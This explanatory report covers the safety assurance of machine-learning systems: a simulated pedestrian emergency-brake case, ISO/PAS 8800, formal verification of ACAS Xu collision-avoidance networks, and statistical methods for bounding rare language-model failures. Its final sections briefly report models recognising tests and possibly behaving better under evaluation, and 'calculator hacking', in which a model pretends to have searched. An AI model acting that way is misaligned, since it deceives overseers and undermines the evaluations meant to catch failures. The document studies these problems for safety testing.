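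The safety cage was meant to solve this problem. Its main part is an autoencoder, a second network that compresses a picture into a much smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from them. The autoencoder learned from the training images, so it should rebuild similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. The error is the average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all pixel values, where xᵢ is a value in the original picture and x′ᵢ is the matching value in the rebuilt one. The cage rejects the detection if the error exceeds 0.004. It reduced the number of false detections from 444 to 13.

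In the independent verification, which used cubes and pyramids, the network alone again failed to meet the target, with 330 false detections in 158,066 images. The cage cut these to 23, or 0.015% of the images, and rejected every cube and pyramid. The team then ran 13 simulated drives with an object on a collision course and repeated them with small random changes, and SMIRK did not brake for an object in any of them.

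The argument is easy to follow from hazard to result, and outsiders can check every number in it. Its weakest part is the definition of a false detection. The network draws a box around each pedestrian, and the team compared it with the correct box by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. A score below 0.5 counts as a false detection. Most of the false detections that remained after the cage were boxes around the distant boy that did not fit well enough. Braking for him would have been right, so the count overstates the danger of ghost braking in this respect.

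### The road worker

The cage examines an image only after the network has found a pedestrian, so it can cancel braking but can't start it when the network overlooks someone. Whenever it rejects a real pedestrian, it adds a miss. Switching the cage on raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The new total is 3.2% of the images, still well below the limit of 7%.

The average conceals large differences between groups. The table covers all distances in the verification data.

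| Group | Images | Missed, cage off | Missed, cage on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 69,291 | 74 | 87 |
| Men | 69,292 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Children | 69,301 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Pedestrians at the edge of the picture | 1,031 | 165 | 226 |

Borg and colleagues examined the results for children separately and found that SMIRK met the thresholds, with 0.81% of children missed within 50 metres. The overall results look worst for children, but nearly all the misses occurred more than 80 metres away, where the requirements do not apply.

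The result for men is more serious. The only man in the verification data is the road worker, and all of the extra misses occurred within 50 metres. The boy, who appears in the same scenarios, accounts for 30,731 images at that range. If the worker accounts for about as many, the cage rejected him in roughly 8% of them, above the 7% limit. His work clothes are the likely reason, because the autoencoder was trained on three figures in casual or business clothes. Road workers are also among the people a driver is most likely to find standing on a country road.

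Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets all its requirements and do not comment on the one pedestrian figure that did much worse than the others. The 7% limit applies to pedestrians as a whole, not to each group separately. But the component must also identify pedestrians within 50 metres whatever their appearance. That requirement has no numerical pass mark, so the team could judge it satisfied without noticing the one figure's poor result.

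People at the edge of the picture had the highest miss rate, 22% with the cage on. The team recorded this weakness in a log of known errors that AMLAS requires, and described it as expected. The log is meant to help the designers of other vehicle systems respond to such errors, but logging the weakness does not settle whether it is acceptable.

A team that noticed the problem with the worker could raise the cage's limit above 0.004, but more objects might then get through and cause ghost braking. It could train the autoencoder on more kinds of clothing, but it would then have to repeat the verification. It could also exclude road workers from the operating conditions, which would make the argument valid again but make the brake much less useful. The safety case has no rule for choosing among these options.

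The worker appeared in four of the 25 simulated drives with pedestrians, and SMIRK braked in time in all four. But four drives are far too few to rule out a problem that affects one image in twelve. Once the cage rejects an object, it also treats that object as unfamiliar from then on, so one early rejection can prevent SMIRK from braking at all.

### What the simulator left out

The survey respondents preferred simulated tests to the other remedies, and SMIRK shows why. The team could produce thousands of dangerous crossings without endangering anyone. The simulator also gave them a perfect test oracle because it records exactly where every pedestrian is. This meant nobody had to label the 185 gigabytes of images and recordings by hand, which ruled out human labeling errors.

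But the simulated world contains only what the team put there, and apart from drifting clouds, the scenery hardly changes. The network learned to tell people from cylinders, and the team showed that the cage worked on cubes and pyramids. A real country road has dogs, bushes, signposts and scarecrows. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their negative examples vary very little, and say that how to specify such examples for simulated data remains an open question.

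The radar was even simpler, with the same signature for every pedestrian and a sphere's signature for every object. Members of the team had earlier found that very similar tests can give considerably different results in two simulators, so a good result in one is weak evidence of performance on a real road.

The image count is also misleading, because the verification data's 200,000-plus images show only three people. Testing on another 10,000 pictures of the businesswoman would teach the team almost nothing about how SMIRK handles a woman in a raincoat. The team tried to make its data fair by including enough women and children, in proportions that roughly match pedestrian deaths in Sweden. But the verification data includes only one woman and one boy, so the results cannot show how SMIRK treats women or children in general.

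SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 drives with a pedestrian, and the team recorded all 25 as passes, even though the car hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one of those two, the pedestrian was running towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second when it hit them. The test checked only whether SMIRK braked. That is a fair way to test the recognition component, since no pedestrian detector can shorten the braking distance, but it doesn't measure whether the pedestrian would survive.

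Even this simplified system took two years and required 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that engineers have to fill in and check argument templates by hand, which may not be practical for large systems with many learned components. The industrial partners were also very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest legal liability, so the team largely removed the record of which partner had contributed what. A carmaker selling real cars could not leave that out, because a safety case should show who vouches for each claim.

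Despite these gaps, SMIRK has requirements that a tester can verify, which some workshop participants had asked for. These include accuracy targets, which the workshops had left undecided. The team answered the question about coverage indirectly, by measuring how much of the operating conditions the tests include rather than how much of the network they run. It chose the 25 drives from 2,430 combinations of speed, distance, angle and other settings so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. The team relied on tests throughout because it considered mathematical proofs too immature for a network as complex as YOLOv5.

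### ISO/PAS 8800 and its successor

In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), which gives carmakers official guidance on machine learning. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue sooner than a full standard. Engineers use it with ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but do not perceive their surroundings well enough. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that a system without complex sensors, such as one that estimates a battery's charge, does not need ISO 21448.

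The ISO specification calls for much of what the SMIRK team produced, including an assurance argument, measurable safety requirements and checks on the data. It also has sections on the differences between virtual and physical testing, collecting data from cars on the road, and re-approving a model after retraining. The SMIRK project, which ran its system only in simulation, contributed little on these topics.

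Hawkins (2025), the lead author of AMLAS, shows in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* how to apply the specification to a network that detects stop signs. Engineers first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. They use the number of signs a car passes in that distance to work out how often it may miss a single sign. They then set a requirement for the network, taking into account how many images the car's decision software needs and how far from the sign the car must start braking. In the example, the network must detect a stop sign correctly in 95% of images within 80 metres.

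This is a better way to set a threshold than borrowing one from an earlier project, but it depends on how misses are distributed. If each image were an independent trial, a network that misses 5% of images would miss five in a row with a probability of 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million. But a sign behind a branch may be hidden in all five. With the cage on, SMIRK missed about 2% of images of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about 0.4% of five-image runs would have contained two or more misses. The actual figure was 2.3%, six times as high.

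ISO/PAS 8800 also has a rule for cases like the road worker. Hawkins explains that developers must identify any safety requirement their system does not fully meet, or meets only for some inputs, and report it to the people responsible for the larger system. Those people might add a second sensor or restrict where the car may drive. The rule helps only if somebody notices the failure, so a team still has to compare its results for each group with the limits.

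The hardest step may be the first, which is turning the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for each component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the specification for assuming that this has already been done. It argues that nobody has done it for cars that drive themselves and ask the driver to take over when necessary. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) found the specification's solutions incomplete for language models that form part of a vehicle's control system.

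ISO is already replacing the specification. It marked the document for revision in February 2026 and has since abandoned the drafts of a two-part version. In June it started work on a separate technical report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. On 7 October it registered two projects for full international standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms and concepts. *Part 2* will set general requirements for any kind of AI, leaving detailed requirements for machine learning to later parts.

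## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving that a network never gives certain wrong advice

The SMIRK team considered mathematical proofs too immature for its pedestrian detector, but researchers have proved much more about smaller networks. The most studied example is an experimental version of ACAS Xu (Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu), which tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its networks take a few numbers as input instead of a photograph, so engineers can state exactly which situations a requirement covers.

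### Forty-five small networks

The designers of ACAS Xu calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for the certified computers on an aircraft. Researchers therefore trained networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues explain in *Reluplex* (2017). These networks were an early prototype. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), by Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, reports that ACAS Xu itself relies on certified tables.

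The advice depends on seven facts. Five describe the encounter as it would look on a map: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The other two are the system's previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. There are five possible pieces of advice, and the researchers used nine values for the time, so they trained 5 × 9 = 45 networks, one for each combination. Each network takes the remaining five facts as its inputs.

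Each network outputs five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", a weak left turn, a weak right turn, a strong left turn and a strong right turn. Weak turns are 1.5 degrees a second and strong turns are 3 degrees a second. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 units between its inputs and outputs, in six layers of 50.

Engineers had earlier tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues did not consider this enough for the networks, because distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, so a fault could lie between two simulated cases.

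### How to show that no counterexample exists

Formal verification starts with a property written as limits on the inputs and outputs. One of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and coming towards the aircraft. They defined the situation by five limits:

- The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away.
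- It lies within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead.
- Its heading is within about 2 degrees of the opposite direction.
- The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more.
- The intruder flies at 960 feet per second or more.

Within these limits, the score for "clear of conflict" must never be the lowest of the five.

Next, a program called a solver searches for a counterexample, an input within the limits for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If it finds one, engineers can confirm the failure by running the network on that input. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input within the limits, including those nobody has tried.

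A solver can establish this because the units are simple. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, then adds the results and a constant to get a number z. If z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Once the solver has assumed whether each unit is active or inactive, the whole network reduces to linear equations and inequalities. The simplex method, a standard procedure for such problems, can determine whether they have a solution.

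This two-unit network, adapted from an example by Katz and colleagues, is small enough to verify by hand. It has one input x. The first unit outputs u = max(0, x), the second outputs w = max(0, −x), and the network's output is y = u + w. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. There are four cases to search for a counterexample.

| First unit | Second unit | Possible values of x | Output y | Can y exceed 1? |
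|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | x | No |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | −x | No |
| Active | Active | 0 only | 0 | No |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 only | 0 | No |

The four cases cover every possible x, and none of them contains a counterexample, so the property holds.

### Postponing the splits

Each additional unit doubles the number of cases, so 300 units give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros, which is too many for any computer to work through. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network, although a method can still be fast on many of them.

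Their program, Reluplex, avoids most of the splitting. It starts with a set of values that may break some of the rules and fixes the violations one at a time. Suppose the claim is that the two-unit network's output, y, stays below 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. A counterexample would be an x in that range that makes y at least 0.5.

1. Reluplex sets every value to 0. This breaks the requirement on y, so it raises y to 0.5.
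2. Now y no longer equals u + w, so it raises u to 0.5.
3. The first unit now outputs 0.5 although the value going into it is 0. Reluplex raises that value to 0.5.
4. The value going into the first unit is x, so x must also be 0.5.
5. The value going into the second unit must then be −0.5. Its output should be 0, which it already is.

Every rule now holds, so x = 0.5 is a counterexample to the claim. Reluplex found it without splitting on the state of any unit.

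In the real networks, one repair often breaks something else, and the same unit may need repair repeatedly. Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. It also tracks the range of values each unit can take. If a unit's z is positive throughout the range, the unit is always active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough for these ranges to determine whether each remaining unit was active. When the assumptions behind a series of splits contradict one another, Reluplex finds the split that caused the contradiction and drops every split made since.

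The researchers compared Reluplex with five existing solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit per question. The best of the five, a commercial program called Gurobi, answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one question.

### Ten properties

Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties that describe sensible advice. Some apply to most of the 45 networks and others to only one.

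| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3 |
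| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
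| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 6 |

The hours exclude attempts that ran out of time. Altogether, Reluplex produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples in about ten days of computing, and left five questions unanswered.

Properties 2 and 8 failed for different reasons. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 turned out to be acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, so the fault was in the property. The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, an input for which the network disagreed with the table it was meant to reproduce. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. A proof applies only to the parameters it was made for, so they would have to redo every proof for the retrained network.

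A counterexample helps with debugging because it gives the exact input that causes a failure, so engineers can reproduce the failure, unlike the vanished recommendation bugs in Montreal. The counterexample doesn't show which parameters caused the failure or what went wrong in training.

Katz and colleagues also checked whether small changes to the inputs could change one network's advice in five situations. In three of them, Reluplex proved that the advice stays the same if no input moves by more than 0.1. In the other two, it found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advice. The researchers could prove a similar property for all situations at once only on small networks, because the solver has to compare two copies of the network, which doubles the number of units it must handle.

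### The network and the aircraft together

The proof of property 3 is less reassuring than it looks. Two aircraft flying head-on at 980 and 960 feet per second approach each other at 1,940 feet per second, so if they are 1,800 feet apart, they will meet in less than a second. The network correctly advises a turn, but even a strong turn changes the heading by less than 3 degrees in that time.

To find out whether the system prevents collisions, Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the movement of the aircraft. They worked backwards from near collisions, which they defined as the aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They divided all such situations into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and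 ran the networks to see if they would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this second by second. If they reached a point where no earlier positions were consistent with the networks' advice, that near collision could not happen. If they could trace it back to a point where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres) apart, the system had been in control throughout and had failed to prevent the near collision.

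To keep the number of situations finite, Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. Whenever they found a failure, they replayed it without the rounding to see if it still occurred.

The search assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed all advice instantly, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed, all of which favoured the system. Even so, it usually found a near collision in less than a minute, and the failures also occurred with the original networks. In one failure, a slow aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster one, and the system turned it back into that path. None of the ten properties forbids this, so the fault could have remained even if Reluplex had proved all ten. To rule it out, someone would first have had to think of this case, as with the toddler in the snowsuit.

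In another failure, an encounter lasting 159 seconds, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran call this jump a strong candidate for the root cause. Checking single outputs would not have exposed the problem, because it shows up only when someone follows the encounter from one second to the next.

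Simulation found some of the failures but missed the more extreme ones. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 near collisions. When the aircraft were closing vertically, there was about one in every 21 million encounters. In 150 million encounters with vertical closing, no near collision involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

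Bak and Tran did prove that the system never allows a near collision in part of the range, when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. However, it applies only to the version of the system that rounds its inputs, so an operator would have to build the rounding into the aircraft. It also checks the distance only once a second, so two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say their method could be extended to cover the time in between.

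### Exact numbers and real computers

Verifiers usually assume that a network calculates with exact numbers, but computers keep a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation. Reluplex itself rounds, because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues had it measure the accumulated error regularly and restore the original figures if the error exceeded one millionth. They acknowledged that this does not guarantee a correct result.

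Jia and Rinard (*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, 2020) used image classifiers to show that rounding can invalidate a proof. They trained one network on handwritten digits and another on small photographs. For 32 images from each collection, they used a verifier called MIPVerify to certify that no slight change to the pixels would change the label.

Jia and Rinard looked for such a change anyway. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just prove the property. They then took the altered version that came closest to getting a different label and made tiny random changes to its pixels. They did this for five common ways of running the network on a processor or graphics card, each of which does the arithmetic differently and so rounds differently. In 82 of the 320 combinations, they found an image with a different label that MIPVerify had ruled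 out. The fastest method, which also has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

The images were chosen to lie on the very edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so the figures don't measure how often rounding would invalidate a proof about an ordinary input. But they show that such a proof doesn't protect against someone looking for a way around it. A verifier can allow for the worst possible rounding, but this requires knowing exactly which software and hardware will run the network. Another remedy is to restrict the network to coarse values, so that rounding errors are too small to matter. Jia and Rinard warn that proving the property for a slightly wider range of inputs doesn't guarantee that it will hold despite rounding errors.

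### How large a network can be

Verifiers have improved a lot since Reluplex. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the latest results of an annual competition between them. The tools had 116 seconds to answer each of 186 questions about the ten ACAS Xu properties. Three tools answered every question, including the five that Reluplex had failed to answer. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

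The largest network in the main part of the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which argues for statistical certification instead, puts the limit of formal verification at a few thousand neurons, but this result shows that the limit is out of date. The paper also objects that the usual methods need full access to the model's parameters, which a company that rents a model over the internet doesn't have, and this objection still holds.

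But the properties proved for VGG-16 are much narrower than those for ACAS Xu. Like the proof about the Labrador, each covers only small changes to one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel. An ACAS Xu property can cover every encounter within a range of distances, angles and speeds, because five numbers for these quantities describe the encounter completely.

A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The competition included three networks for recognising traffic signs, each with fewer than 2 million parameters. No tool proved any of the 45 properties set for these networks, and the best tool found counterexamples to 36. The three networks had scored between 82% and 96% on their German test images.

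Some questions now include how the system controlled by the network moves, as in Bak and Tran's analysis. For one set of questions, the researchers who supplied the networks had built the physics of simple control tasks into them, and a property had to hold in every state the system could be in. Three tools answered all 12 questions, six with proofs and six with counterexamples. These systems have only two to six variables.

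Proofs about language are at an earlier stage. One set of 1,080 questions was about tiny sentence classifiers, such as one that recognises when someone asks a chatbot if it is a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and each proof covers a block of such lists around a sentence and its paraphrases. Two tools answered every question and found counterexamples for 662 of them. The proofs do not cover the language model itself, and a counterexample may be a list of numbers that no real sentence produces.

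Verifiers are software and have bugs too. α,β-CROWN gave one invalid answer in the main part of the competition, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Vibecheck, which Stony Brook researchers created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second and gave none. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network. Rounding makes this hard in borderline cases, so they run every network on one fixed version of the software. A report that no counterexample exists is harder to check. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to produce a proof of such a report that another program can check.

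### What aviation authorities ask for

Under the usual aviation standards, developers trace each piece of software back to a requirement, since code they can't trace might do something nobody intended. They can't trace a neural network this way, because no single parameter corresponds to a requirement. Aviation developers therefore have a particular reason to check that unintended behavior is absent.

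Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, contributed three networks to the competition for this reason. The networks estimate how long a mechanical component will last. The company says that checking whether such networks are correct and robust is a crucial step in showing "the absence of unintended functionalities". One of the properties it wants checked, for example, is that the estimate stays within an expected range when the sensor readings are within given limits. Seven tools answered all 62 questions about whether a property holds, and found counterexamples in 17 cases.

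EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses the term "learning assurance" for the evidence it expects about how developers trained and checked a model. It oversaw a two-year project in which Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for concrete ways to provide such evidence.

The industry is still writing its own standard, so manufacturers have no published joint standard for how much proof is enough. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and its American counterpart SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it, under the name ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The draft went out for comment in August 2025, as EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, but they missed that date.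 The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents on use cases and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, are due in mid-2027.

There may be a simpler solution for ACAS Xu. Boniol and colleagues compress the original table into a binary decision diagram, which gives exactly the same advice. Checking a property then takes a few efficient logical operations, and if the property fails, the method produces a precise counterexample. This removes the need for an opaque model, but it works only because someone had already calculated the right advice for every entry in the table.

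## Language models in mass use: estimating failures too rare to show up in tests

An ACAS Xu network takes only five numbers as input, so a single proof can cover a whole range of encounters. Nobody can describe everything a person might type to a chatbot with a few numbers, so developers of language models mostly test on samples of conversations and count the failures. People send these models billions of queries a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). At that volume, a failure too rare to appear in testing can still happen every day.

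### What a clean test run proves

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot must never tell customers to double a prescribed dose. Its developers run n test conversations and find no such advice. If the failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how high p could be before a clean run would be surprising, which by convention means a probability below 5%, the developers solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

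Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because if the true rate were higher, more than 95% of test runs of this size would include at least one failure.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day the bound still allows, at a million conversations a day |
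|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The last column shows how many failures a day the tests cannot rule out, not how many to expect. After 30,000 tests without a failure, the chatbot may never fail, but it could still fail 100 times a day.

A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developers would then need about 47,000 tests to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If they fix the fault, they need to test the chatbot on new conversations, because they have adjusted it to the old ones and a clean result on those no longer supports the bound.

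The calculation also makes three assumptions that are doubtful for language models: the tests are independent, the test conversations resemble real ones, and the test oracle catches every failure.

### Asking again and asking differently

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer nine times and a bad one the tenth. But if a failure depends entirely on the prompt, repeating the prompt adds nothing. Developers who run 300 prompts 100 times each to reach 30,000 tests have then really run only 300, and the bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100.

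*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google benchmark that measures how much failures depend on the prompt and how much on chance. Each of its 136 families of prompts has one simple task, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, and three close variants of it. Eighteen models answered every prompt six times. The five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try.

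The main score, which is stricter, is the probability that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of a family's four prompts four times. A prompt's score is the chance that four tries picked from the model's six are all correct. If c of the six were correct, this chance is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. One wrong answer in six therefore cuts the prompt's score from 1 to 5/15, or one third. The family's score is the product of its four prompt scores. The five best models averaged 85.8% on this measure.

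Models with similar average scores can differ widely in consistency. On a single try, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8%. When all 16 answers had to be right, they scored 63.0% and 92.4%.

These results also show that the tests are not independent. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 answers right about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few prompts. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and half from prompts it got wrong only sometimes. Repeating prompts helps testers find the intermittent failures, but they can find the consistent ones only if their tests include the prompts that trigger them.

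A prompt that a model fails on can look much like one it handles well. In one family of four spatial-reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three prompts together produced 11 wrong answers in 324 tries, so testing just those three would have given little reason to worry.

The benchmark does not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of a few slightly older models had failed. People working alone with pen and paper answered 90.8% of the original tasks correctly.

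Rewording also affects agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) gave agents 20 tasks, such as booking a flight, and had a program check the final records so that the results did not depend on anyone's judgement of the text. With the original instructions, agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs. When Gupta paraphrased the instructions, reordered them and added irrelevant details and corrections, the figure fell to 88.1%, an increase from five failures to 19 in 160 runs. When travel tasks were run twice, one agent design succeeded in 87.5% of single runs but completed only 75% of the tasks both times. The test was small and the models are now old, so these figures are rough.

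### Testing on real conversations

Test conversations often differ from real ones because developers pick prompts that are difficult or likely to cause trouble. Models can also recognize tests, and may behave better when they do. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own transcripts into tests and real use (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). It classified 99% to 100% of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use.

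Williams and colleagues test new models on old conversations. They take ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests. OpenAI now uses this method in its pre-release safety reviews, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

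The researchers compared the method's forecasts with what happened after four releases. Where a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The simulation predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate on average than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one, although it was usually more accurate where the rate had changed a lot.

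The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the large errors arose because the simulated environment differed from the real one, for example in how tools behaved. Changes in what users asked for mattered less.

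Using real conversations makes a test more representative but not larger. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. By the calculation above, the simulation has about a 10% chance of catching such a failure.

### When the judge misses a failure

A person checking one conversation a minute would need 50,000 hours to check three million. Developers therefore use another language model for most of the judging, and that model also makes mistakes.

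Suppose the pharmacy's judge notices only half of the dangerous replies. A clean run of 30,000 then shows only that the rate of noticed failures is below 1 in 10,000. The true rate could be twice that, or 200 failures a day. If the judge catches a share s of all failures, the bound becomes 3/(s × n). To estimate s, the developers need a collection of known failures, which is hard to assemble when failures are rare.

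False alarms cause a different problem, because people have to check each one. Kelly and colleagues had a second model review the answers that their judge had marked wrong, and it found 3% of these potentially correct or defensible. That is about 0.3% of all answers, but at that rate 30,000 tests would produce about 90 false alarms. The review did not cover answers that the judge had marked right, which are the ones that matter when a test run finds no failures.

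Checking a forecast against real use may not reveal a weak judge. Williams and colleagues used the same judges before and after release, so a failure the judges could not recognise would be missing from both the forecast and the figures from real use, and the forecast would still look accurate.

### Forecasting from the ten worst queries

An ordinary test records only whether an answer was acceptable, so a query that nearly always gets a safe answer looks the same as one that always does. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the difference and use it to predict failures that have not happened yet. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model would give a bad answer, which they call the elicitation probability. The forecast then takes four steps:

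1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in a small sample.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to a larger n, read off the score expected for the worst of n queries, and convert it back into a probability.

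The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies extremes such as record floods and heatwaves. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line straight on this scale.

For example, suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the worst query has one of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, between the worst query in 100 and the worst in 1,000. If the line is straight, each further tenfold increase in queries reduces it by a third again, to about 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce a bad answer about once in 60 tries, compared with once in 10,000 for the worst query in the sample.

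Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer think a model is safe.

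Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute. But a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The method depends on only ten queries, so an unlucky sample can skew the forecast. It also assumes that future queries come from the same source as the sample, but attackers change their queries when the old ones fail. The forecasts of the worst query extended to at most 900 times as many queries as the sample contained. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold for billions of queries, but checking this would require running billions.

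### Making rare outputs common

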